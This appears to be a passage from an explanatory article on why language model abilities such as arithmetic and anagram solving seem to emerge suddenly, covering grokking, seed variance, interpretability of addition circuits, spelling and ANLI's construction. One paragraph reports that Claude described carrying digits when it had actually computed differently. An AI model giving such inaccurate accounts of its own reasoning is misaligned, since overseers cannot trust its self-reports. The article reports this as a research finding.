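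Their best-known example is division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving new problems until 100,000 steps, and it needed almost a million to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues chose settings that emphasised the delay. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training problems and on new ones rose at more similar times. On a related task, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the typical learning time by 40–50%. At that rate, learning would take five to eight times as long with five points removed.

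Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, identified what was improving during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. They found that the network converts each number to an angle on a circle, adds the angles by rotation and reads off the result, using five wave frequencies at once.

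Knowing the method let the researchers define two hidden measures of progress. For the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the network's output that use the five frequencies, which shows how well the circular method works by itself. For the excluded loss, they removed those parts and tested the network on its training data, which shows how well it does from memory.

| Passes through the data | Loss on new sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
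|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network thus built the circular method over about 8,000 passes while its performance on new sums did not change. That performance improved only after the network had lost its memorised answers. Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights that pushes a network towards simpler solutions, caused this loss.

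This is strong evidence that a flat score can hide steady progress, but it doesn't give forecasters an early warning. Nanda and colleagues could calculate the restricted loss only because they knew which five frequencies the finished network would use, and they say they have no general way to predict when the change will come. The useful measure also depends on the operation. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one measure of wave patterns tracks progress on modular addition and another on modular multiplication.

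The delay between memorising and generalising probably tells us little about GPT-3, which did not make thousands of passes over one small table. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced the same delay on images, language and molecules and removed it from arithmetic-like tasks, so it depends on how researchers set up the training. In Nanda's experiments, the delay disappeared when the network had enough data. Loss on the training sums and on new sums then fell together, though still sharply and only after some time.

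### The same model trained 200 times

In these experiments, the wave patterns develop from random starting weights, a process that *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares to a lottery. Zhao and colleagues measured how much chance matters by training the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

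Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The answers were written in reverse, and extra symbols marked matching positions in the numbers. They varied model size by changing either the number of layers or the number of attention heads in each layer. An attention head is a part of a transformer that carries information between tokens, and each head has its own pattern for selecting which earlier tokens to use.

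At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters: runs that could do the longer sums and runs that mostly couldn't. As models grew, the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs, but the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst digit of each answer, so the strictness of exact match did not create them.

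Suppose, for example, that a successful run scores 100% and a failed one scores 0%, and that the chance of success is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 32% chance of finding that only the small model fails and a 32% chance of finding that only the large model succeeds. Either result looks like a threshold, even though the chance of success rises steadily with size. There is also a 20% chance that a larger model fails while a smaller one succeeds.

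GPT-3's addition scores show no reversal of that kind. This is only weak evidence against luck playing a role, because four out of five series in the example show no reversal either. LaMDA's arithmetic scores jumped at about five times the model size that GPT-3's did, and luck could also explain some of that difference.

Success did require a minimum size. Highly successful runs first appeared, quite suddenly, when models had three layers or two heads per layer. On a second task, counting from one number to another, single-layer models of every width failed on sequences longer than those in training, though all were nearly perfect at familiar lengths. But the minimum size was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size would usually overestimate it.

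On the counting task, adding heads within a certain range lowered the share of successful runs, and the average score dropped and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving throughout. A dip in a scaling curve may therefore mean that fewer runs learned the skill, rather than that larger models perform it worse.

The comparison with GPT-3 isn't exact. Zhao's models were trained on many addition examples and tested on longer numbers than those in training, while GPT-3 was tested on short sums after training on text with relatively little arithmetic. Both had to generalize beyond their training examples, but nobody has shown that luck matters equally in both cases.

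### Patching in attention heads

Zhao and colleagues compared models after training, whereas Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the moment within each training run when a skill appeared. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, using ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to repeat a string of numbers, so after "1 ... 9 1 ... 8" it should write 9. They counted the skill as present once the correct token became the most probable.

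Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between runs of the same size. In a single run, the probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so this jump is further evidence that sudden learning is not just an effect of how answers are scored.

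Baherwani and colleagues suspected that the models had suddenly learned which parts of the prompt to attend to. To test this, they took the first saved copy that succeeded and the one just before it, which failed. They ran both on the same prompt, but in the failing copy they replaced the attention patterns of some heads with those of the successful copy and changed nothing else. They first replaced one head at a time to find the 16 with the largest effect, then replaced several together.

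The patched heads recovered most of the difference in the probability of the right answer, and replacing more heads gave a larger improvement. On the repetition task, one head had learned to look at the previous token and another to find the token to copy, and the model needed both. The test also worked on completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name in a sentence about two people.

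An intervention like this is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, but it identifies only the last part the model was missing. Saved copies are at most 1,000 steps apart, so the failing copy may already have learned everything else the task requires. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads by their effect on the prompt they were testing, which probably makes the heads look somewhat more important than they are. The model learned different prompts for the repetition task at different times. The sets of important heads for these prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% expected by chance, so the prompts relied only partly on the same heads.

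Baherwani and colleagues also built a task to find out why good attention patterns are hard to learn. The model reads 16 random bits and writes 16 new ones. Each new bit is 1 if three particular input bits contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The model has to discover which three matter for each new bit. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time it learned the rule for another output bit. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right bits, the model learned smoothly and almost at once, so the slow part had been finding the relevant bits rather than doing the easy calculation on them.

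Longer inputs made this search much harder. With 8 input bits, the model learned the task regardless of how many bits each output depended on. With 32, it almost never learned the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. More attention heads helped, perhaps because each one is another chance to find the right pattern. This may be why larger models are more likely to succeed.

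Column addition and anagrams also require a model to look at particular positions, so the same obstacle may well affect them, though Baherwani and colleagues tested neither task. This would fit the order in which GPT-3's addition scores rose, since longer numbers have more positions to search.

### Thresholds in loss

Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a certain value, such as about 2.1 for the OPT models. They therefore suggested defining an emergent ability as one that appears in models with lower loss and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the scores of models with higher loss.

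Zhao and colleagues have evidence that almost identical training runs can end with different MMLU scores, which a loss threshold doesn't explain. They took Qwen2.5, a language model with 500 million parameters, replaced the weights in its last layers with random ones, and trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU exam questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 10% exam questions, the runs split into two groups. One scored near zero on MMLU because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The runs' overall training losses formed a smooth distribution with a single peak rather than two groups.

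So loss can't fully determine whether a model has a skill. Du's thresholds and Zhao's clusters are compatible if models with loss well above the threshold almost never have the skill, models with loss well below it almost always do, and the outcome in between depends on chance. With the same mixture, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 learned the answer format in every run.

### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

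Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest how loss could fall steadily even if skills appear suddenly. They hypothesize that a network's knowledge comes in separate chunks, or quanta. A model either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the skills that text requires most often first. With enough skills, the individual jumps combine into a smooth curve.

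The mathematics is short. Suppose text calls for the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and a model pays a fixed extra penalty each time it lacks the skill it needs. Once it has learned the first n skills, its extra loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

extra loss ∝ 1/(n+1)^(1+a) + 1/(n+2)^(1+a) + … ≈ constant × n^(−a)

This is a power law, like the one Kaplan and colleagues found. The number of skills can depend on the data as well as the model's size. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeated passes over the same text add no new rare skills, so a larger model benefits only to the extent that the text contains more for it to learn.

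Suppose, for example, that a = 1 and that the number of skills learned doubles each time model size doubles. A narrow test requires only skill 50. A broad test has four equal parts, which require skills 5, 15, 30 and 60.

| Skills learned | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text that needs a missing skill | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Score on the broad test | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
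| Score on the narrow test | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The loss halves with each doubling and the broad score rises in a straight line, while the narrow score stays at zero and then jumps. Skill 50 comes up about once in 4,000 tokens, so learning it hardly affects the loss. Real loss curves fall far more slowly, but the contrast is the same. Between the GPT-3 models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the scaling law implies that the loss falls by about 5%, while the score on three-digit addition rose about ninefold.

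This is a more precise version of Finnveden's idea that arithmetic has a trick. It predicts that performance on a narrow task will jump at a model size that depends on how rare the skill is in the training text, so adding examples of the task should let smaller models learn it. It also predicts gradual progress on ANLI, which requires many kinds of knowledge and reasoning. ANLI's flat results can fit this explanation only if most of its items depend on rare skills.

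The evidence for the theory is suggestive. Michaud and colleagues used a language model's gradients, the adjustments that training would make to its parameters, to sort its behaviour into skills. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow the power law that the theory requires. The Pythia results also fit the theory, since continuing a numbered list was one of the skills they identified. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports an abrupt change in a small model's vocabulary that was not visible in the loss curve, which also fits the theory.

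But many theories are consistent with a smooth curve, and this one makes some wrong predictions. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, skill 50 in the example should take 2,500 times as long as skill 1. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that a model with this assumption predicts the effect of size on loss well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. GPT-3's arithmetic scores also aren't all-or-nothing. The 13-billion-parameter model got 55.5% of two-digit additions right, so if separate skills underlie its score, two-digit addition must involve several of them.

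### From small models to large ones

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction about rare skills directly in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text and mixed in two artificial tasks: modular addition and comparing two items in a hidden order. Both tasks used 100 randomly chosen tokens in place of numbers, so the models could not have learned the answers from anything else in the text. They varied the frequency of the tasks from roughly 1,000 examples per batch of training text to one every ten batches.

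Larger models learned rarer tasks, and models learned frequent tasks before rare ones. On modular addition, only the larger models trained with more frequent examples learned to solve new problems. These results support the claim that the size at which a skill appears depends on the training data. They also support the claim that delayed generalisation can happen during ordinary language model training, not only in tiny networks trained on a single task.

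Huang and colleagues also explain why size helps. When a small model sees an example of a rare task, it learns a little, but updates from common text overwrite this before the next example arrives. A larger model has enough capacity to keep it. To test this, they kept the total number of examples fixed but grouped them together, with up to 100 batches between groups. The longer the gap, the worse the models did on the task. Updates from other text often interfered with the comparison task in a model with 20 million parameters, but in one with a billion they had almost no effect in the direction that mattered for the task.

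This result is the most relevant to GPT-3, because the models had to learn arithmetic from a small part of a large body of text, as GPT-3 did. The models in Lee's and Nanda's experiments trained only on arithmetic. Those experiments show that small networks can add, but they can't show at what size a general language model will start to add.

Even so, the largest of Huang's models is smaller than the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, which still failed at three-digit addition. Baherwani's largest model has less than one four-hundredth of the full GPT-3's parameters, and they say it is an open question whether their results extend to larger models and more sophisticated skills. The general lessons probably carry over: progress can be hidden, learning depends on the training data, and larger models are more likely to learn a skill. But the specific numbers are probably particular to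 the small models, and nobody can work out where GPT-3's scores would rise by looking at how many examples or layers a toy model needed to learn addition.

Size barely helps with some skills. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues gave LaMDA models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters extra training on deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The training strings had 10 to 21 bits, and the test strings had up to 40. All the models did well at familiar lengths and failed in much the same way on longer strings. Models of all sizes seemed to count the ones all at once instead of working through the string bit by bit, and what they learned about one count did not transfer to another.

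## What models compute when they add or unscramble

Finnveden's idea of a trick assumes that a model learns one general method and applies it to nearly every problem. A score can't show whether this is true, because a model can reach 80% with a general method that sometimes fails or with a set of shortcuts that covers most of the test. Better evidence comes from models' errors, their training text and their internal workings.

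### Clues from errors and training text

Brown and colleagues found 17 of the three-digit addition problems in GPT-3's training text, and a similar search found 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. Copying those 17 sums would explain about 1% of the full model's correct answers on the addition test. The addition search covered only problems written with a plus sign or the word "plus", so it would have missed sums in columns or tables, but the small number of matches makes wholesale memorisation unlikely.

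How common a number is in the training text still matters. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and public training text. They asked it to add or multiply a number below 100 and a number up to 50. They then compared its accuracy on the most common tenth of the first numbers with its accuracy on the least common tenth. With two to sixteen solved examples in the prompt, the results were:

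| | Overall accuracy | Gap between common and rare numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88–91% | 15–17 points |
| Multiplication | 36–43% | 71–78 points |

Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times. Part of the gap may exist because common numbers such as 10 and 20 are also easier to multiply. The gap nearly vanished when models converted decades to years, which only requires appending a 0.

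The two findings are compatible because a model can memorise facts about numbers without memorising whole sums. Suppose it has to learn facts about each number separately, such as that 23 ends in 3 and lies between 20 and 30. It will learn these facts better for numbers it sees often, and it can then use them in sums it has never seen.

Brown and colleagues took GPT-3's missed carries as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. A missed carry in 36 + 59, for example, gives 85 instead of 95. People make this mistake when adding in columns, but a model can make it without using that method.

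### Many small rules: 226 − 68

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the internal computations of GPT-J, a Pythia model and two sizes of Meta's open Llama 3 models. Their main example is 226 − 68 in the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which represents each of these numbers and the answer, 158, as a single token.

Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer contains thousands of neurons, simple units that respond to patterns in their input. To find which parts matter for arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on 226 − 68 and replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. They counted a part as important if the swap made the model less likely to answer 158 or more likely to answer 38. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the minus sign to the end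 of the prompt, where neurons in the second half of the model produce the answer.

Most of the important neurons follow simple rules that each raise the scores of some answers, and the model writes the answer with the highest total. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, suppose a second rule favours even answers when both numbers are even, and a third favours answers ending in 8 when the numbers end in 6 and 8. Of the 31 numbers in the range, only 158, 168 and 178 fit all three rules, and a rule with a narrower range can put 158 ahead. Nikankin and colleagues call this set of rules a "bag of heuristics".

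The circuit they identified accounts for 96% of the model's performance on the four basic operations. They tested this by holding everything outside the circuit at its average activity and measuring how highly the model still scored the right answer. They used only problems that the whole model answers correctly, so the figure is weak evidence about its mistakes. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough, and 91% of these fitted a recognisable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell no further because the model uses several rules for each problem.

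In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems answered wrongly had more relevant neurons on average, so the errors did not come from a lack of rules. But those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less than in the problems answered correctly.

### Angles on a circle: 48 + 76

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, a Pythia model and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100, and found that nine quantities capture most of what the models use to represent a number *a*:

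*a*, and cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity places the number on a line, and each of the other pairs places it on a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle, as a small network does in modular addition. For 48 + 76, this gives:

| Circle repeats every | Turn for 48 | Turn for 76 | Total, ignoring full turns | What it shows about the sum |
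|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Even |
| 5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 4 more than a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 4/10 | Ends in 4 |
| 100 | 48/100 | 76/100 | 24/100 | Last two digits are 24 |

The position on the line separates 124 from 24. The smaller circles make the result more precise. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100, so a small error there could turn 24 into 25, but they are 36 degrees apart on the circle of 10 and opposite each other on the circle of 2.

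To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with a different first number, then inserted their nine-quantity version of the original number. This raised the original answer's score 86% as much as inserting the model's complete internal state. Inserting a nine-term polynomial, which has no circles, raised it 37% as much. When they held 99% of GPT-J's neurons at their average activity, the model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly.

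They could not isolate the step that adds the angles, but they suspect that the model uses an identity such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models. For both reasons, other methods may operate alongside this one.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced the adding step in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. The neurons form separate groups, each of which computes the sum's position on a circle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer instead left it at 86%. Switching off only the two neurons for odd and even shifted probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

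The model uses the same neurons for questions that don't look like sums. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the internal state from this question to an unrelated addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. This is good evidence for a general adding mechanism, though only in one model and for small numbers.

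### Two paths to an answer: 36 + 59

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum at about 92 by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60. The other path finds the last digit with a part of the model that acts like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95.

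The researchers tested this by reversing the activity of the parts that represent a final 6. The model then answered 98, which keeps the right tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Doing the same for the final 9 gave 91, which has no similarly simple explanation. They used a simplified substitute for the model that doesn't reproduce all of its activity, so the two paths are probably not the model's whole method.

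When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the 1, which doesn't match the computation they had traced. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of the method it uses.

The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active outside explicit sums, such as when the model predicts that volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 appeared in 1995. Replacing it with the entry for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports similar neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum, and others for whether the sum is even.

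### Is this an algorithm?

These accounts describe much of the same machinery in different terms. For example, a neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 is one of Nikankin's rules, part of Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle of 10, and the end of the last-digit path in Claude. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the addition circuit as general and reliable, but notes that it consists of parallel computations that are individually ambiguous and together indicate one answer.

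An algorithm gives the right answer on every input of its kind, while a heuristic does so only on some. The rule for the last digit is an algorithm, since numbers ending in 6 and 9 always have a sum ending in 5. The estimate of the sum's size is a heuristic. Combining the two gives the exact sum whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from it. In 36 + 59, an estimate of 92 is closer to 95 than to any other number ending in 5, so the model can get the right answer without carrying.

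If the estimate were 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also the answer a missed carry would give. GPT-3's carrying errors are therefore no evidence that it added in columns, since a model with a good last-digit rule and a poor estimate would make them too.

### Carrying in longer sums

All these studies used numbers that fit into one token, so the model could produce the whole answer in one step. On longer sums, a model writes the answer in pieces, starting on the left, and has to work out each carry before writing the digits to the right.

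Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They found that the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

carry potential = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the total in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is the whole-number part of the carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the hundreds digit of the answer is 5 + 1 = 6.

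On this account, the model estimates the carry potential with some noise. A small error rarely matters at 1.51, but at 1.98 it can turn a carry of 1 into a carry of 2. The model's errors did cluster where the carry potential was near a whole number, and the wrong digits were typically off by one. Simple classifiers could often read the right digit from the model's internal state even when the model wrote a wrong one. Wen and colleagues corrected some of the mistakes by reading the column total and the carry in a similar way.

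A model can do well on GPT-3's tests without a complete method for carrying. With two numbers, the next column to the right settles the carry unless its digits add up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten. Consider a rule that looks only at that column and assumes there is no carry when the digits add up to 9. It fails on 347 + 256, where the 13 in the units column pushes the tens from 9 to 10, and gives 503 instead of 603. On random sums, the rule would score as follows:

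| Digits in each number | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-column rule | 95.5% | 91% | 87% | 83% |
| Full GPT-3 | 100% | 80% | 26% | about 10% |

A shortcut could therefore easily reach GPT-3's 80% on three-digit sums. The table also shows that long chains of carries are too rare to explain why GPT-3 did so badly on four and five digits. Most of the decline must have another cause, such as the difficulty of lining up digits across tokens.

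Transformers can learn exact methods when their training requires it. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small model trained only on addition, whose method the researchers verified completely. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small multiplication model represents each carry explicitly when a space before each digit of the answer gives it a place to do so. It suggests that large language models lack a systematic carry because their training data did not require them to learn one. This is plausible, since ordinary text contains many short sums and few that a shortcut would get wrong.

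### How models store spelling

Solving letter puzzles depends on the information a model has about the letters inside a token. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested whether models could write out a token's letters with spaces between them. They used four models of about 7 billion parameters because smaller ones, such as those with 3 billion, had not spelled well enough in preliminary trials. Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of tokens correctly, while Amber spelled 59%. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and became less accurate with each later letter.

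The researchers then trained classifiers to read the letters from the models' internal states. A transformer starts by converting each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In three of the four models, a classifier could read the first letter from the embedding more than 80% of the time, but it did worse on each later letter. In later layers, the letter the model was about to write became much easier to read. In Llama, this happened a little before the middle of the model. The models therefore seem to reconstruct most of a spelling one letter at a time as they write it, instead of reading it off the embedding.

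This may explain why models can spell words they can't unscramble. When a model writes "o p p o n e n t", it only has to find the next letter at each step. To solve the anagram "opoepnnt", it may have to produce "opponent" as a single token, so it needs to compare the letters of the whole word with the scramble before writing anything.

Models learn spelling from several sources, which *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) separated by altering training text in controlled ways. The tokenizer's merge rules, the limits on how letters combine within words, grammar, and the meanings of parts of words all contribute. For example, a token that appears where past-tense verbs usually go probably ends in "ed". These partial clues build up across many words, much like the facts about single numbers that help with addition.

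### Why some word puzzles need a search

To remove inserted symbols, a model can simply copy every second character, while rotated letters and anagrams require a search for an arrangement that makes a word. The number of possible arrangements differs greatly between the puzzles:

| Puzzle | Answer | Possible arrangements | Full GPT-3's score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted symbols | succession | 1 | 67.2% |
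| Rotated letters | inevitably | 10 | 37.9% |
| Easier anagrams | opponent | 24 | 39.7% |
| Harder anagrams | corruption | 10,080 | 15.1% |
| Reversed words | objects | 1 | 0.4% |

For the first four puzzles, the scores roughly follow the size of the search. But a model can avoid trying every arrangement by starting from words it knows and favouring those that share features with the scramble, such as a first letter of "c", a last letter of "n" and a "p" somewhere between. Each feature would make many words more likely, as Nikankin's rules do for numbers. A model would then solve a few more puzzles with each new word or feature it learned, which fits the steady rise in anagram scores. However, none of these circuit studies examined unscrambling.

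Reversed words are an exception to this pattern. Restoring them takes no search, only a rule that people find simple, yet every GPT-3 model failed at it. To turn "stcejbo" into "objects", a model must start with the last letter and work backwards, and Hiraoka and Inui found that models have the least information about the later letters in a token. Ordinary text also gives a model constant practice at copying forwards but almost none at copying backwards. Either could explain the failure.

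### Can small rules produce a jump?

A model's score can rise quickly while its method stays the same. Suppose a model always gets the last digit of a two-digit sum right and estimates the sum's size with errors that follow a bell curve. It answers correctly whenever its estimate is off by less than 5. If the errors have a standard deviation of 20, it gets 20% of sums right. Halving the standard deviation to 10, then 5, then 2.5 raises the score to 38%, 68% and 95%.

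However, gradually better estimates would not easily explain GPT-3's jump from 12% to 56% on two-digit addition. The standard deviation would have to fall from about 33 to 6.5 while model size less than doubled. A new rule could explain the jump more easily. With a standard deviation of 6.5 and no information about the last digit, a model would get only 6% of sums right. Learning to add the last digits would raise this to 56%, even if its estimates did not improve. One more heuristic can therefore cause a jump by making the existing ones much more useful.

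GPT-3's wrong answers could help distinguish these explanations. If the last digit was usually right before the jump, better estimates are the more likely cause. If it was usually wrong before the jump and right afterwards, the model probably learned a new rule. Brown and colleagues mentioned the missed carries but did not report how often the last digit was right.

Nikankin and colleagues tracked the rules through the training of a Pythia model and found that the rules accumulated steadily, with no sign of a different method earlier on. But they started with the copy saved after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, the earliest one that was good at arithmetic, so they did not observe the period when the score was rising.

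A model's score can rise suddenly without the model learning a new algorithm, and when it does learn one, it may do so gradually. In Nanda's small networks, an exact method for modular addition developed gradually while performance on new sums stayed flat. In large models, the evidence on short sums suggests several parallel rules, some exact and some approximate, rather than a single algorithm. Among GPT-3's tasks, symbol removal is the best remaining candidate for a single algorithm, since one copying rule solves every problem and the score jumped.

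## How ANLI was built and what its scores measure

ANLI's flat scores may come partly from how researchers built the test. Keeping only items that fooled a particular model lowers the scores of other models that make similar mistakes. A model can therefore do no better than guessing on ANLI and still be good at ordinary inference.

### From passage to test item

Nie and colleagues recruited writers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each item went through these steps:

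1. The writer receives a passage and a label, such as contradiction, and writes a hypothesis to match.
2. The target model, which the writer is trying to fool, labels the pair. The writer sees how much probability it gave to each label.
3. If the model is right, the writer tries again with the same passage and label, up to a limit of 5 tries in the first round and 10 in later rounds. If the model is wrong, the writer explains why it might have failed.
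4. Two other workers, the verifiers, label each item that fooled the model. If they disagree, a third breaks the tie.
5. If the verifiers confirm the writer's label, the item can enter the training, development or test set. Items that the model got right can enter only the training set.

Writers earned a bonus for every item that fooled the model and passed the check.

In round 1, the target was BERT, a Google model that Nie and colleagues had further trained on two older collections of inference items. One was SNLI, whose passages are image captions, and the other was MNLI, which covers more kinds of text. For round 2, they switched to RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, and added the round 1 items to its training data. For round 3, they also added the round 2 items. In both later rounds, they trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random seeds and picked one at random for each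 turn, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa copies | RoBERTa copies |
| Verified errors, as a share of items written | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per verified error (seconds) | 199 | 355 | 284 |
| Target's score on the test set | 0.0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |

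The target models became harder to fool. Writers fooled BERT with nearly one item in five, but the round 3 target with only about one in twelve. The error rate rose slightly between rounds 2 and 3, probably because round 3 added new kinds of text, since the rate on Wikipedia passages kept falling, to 6.9%.

The round 1 target scores zero by design, since the round 1 test set contains only items it misclassified. The later targets score above zero because an item had to fool only the copy in use at the time, and another copy might classify it correctly. Their scores are still far below the 33% expected from guessing, so most items that fooled one copy also fooled the others.

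### The shortcuts in older tests

Nie and colleagues built ANLI this way because models could do well on the older tests without much inference. One shortcut is to guess entailment when the hypothesis repeats the words of the passage. That guess is usually good, but "Bill bit John" doesn't entail "John bit Bill". *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) describes HANS, a test made of template sentences on which such shortcuts fail. None of the leading models could solve HANS when it came out.

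Another shortcut is to ignore the passage altogether. People have habits when they write hypotheses, such as using "not" more often in contradictions, and a model can learn these habits. Nie and colleagues measured this by training one RoBERTa model on whole items and another on the hypotheses alone. Both trained on ANLI and the older collections together, and their scores in percent were:

| The model sees | SNLI | MNLI | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
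|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and hypothesis | 92.6 | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| Hypothesis only | 71.4 | 60.2 | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

On SNLI, the model without the passage scored more than twice the chance level. The clues that made this possible are weaker in ANLI, but some remain. In round 3, giving the model the passage added only 1.6 points.

A score in the low 40s therefore doesn't prove that a model can infer anything, and GPT-3's best score, on round 3, was 40%. But GPT-3 probably didn't reach that score by using writers' habits, because it saw only 50 solved examples, whereas RoBERTa trained on about 163,000 ANLI items. A hypothesis-only model trained only on SNLI and MNLI scored 32.2% on round 3, so the habits it had learned from those older collections didn't help.

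### The skills that ANLI items require

One ANLI passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 horror film with the same title. The hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." The correct label is entailment, but the target model chose contradiction. To label it correctly, a reader has to notice that two films share the title, know that the hypothesis was written in 2019, and work out each film's age.

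Williams, Thrush and Kiela, in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2022), sorted all 3,200 development items by the skills they require. A linguist spent several hundred hours sorting them and counted a skill only if a person would need it to reach the right label. The table gives the percentage of items that require each skill.

| Skill | What it covers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
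|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Outside facts, plausibility, parts and wholes | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| Numerical | Dates, ages, counting | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Basic | Negation, comparison, cause and effect, idioms | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Tricky | Word order, hints, wordplay | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| Reference | Who or what a name or pronoun refers to | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |

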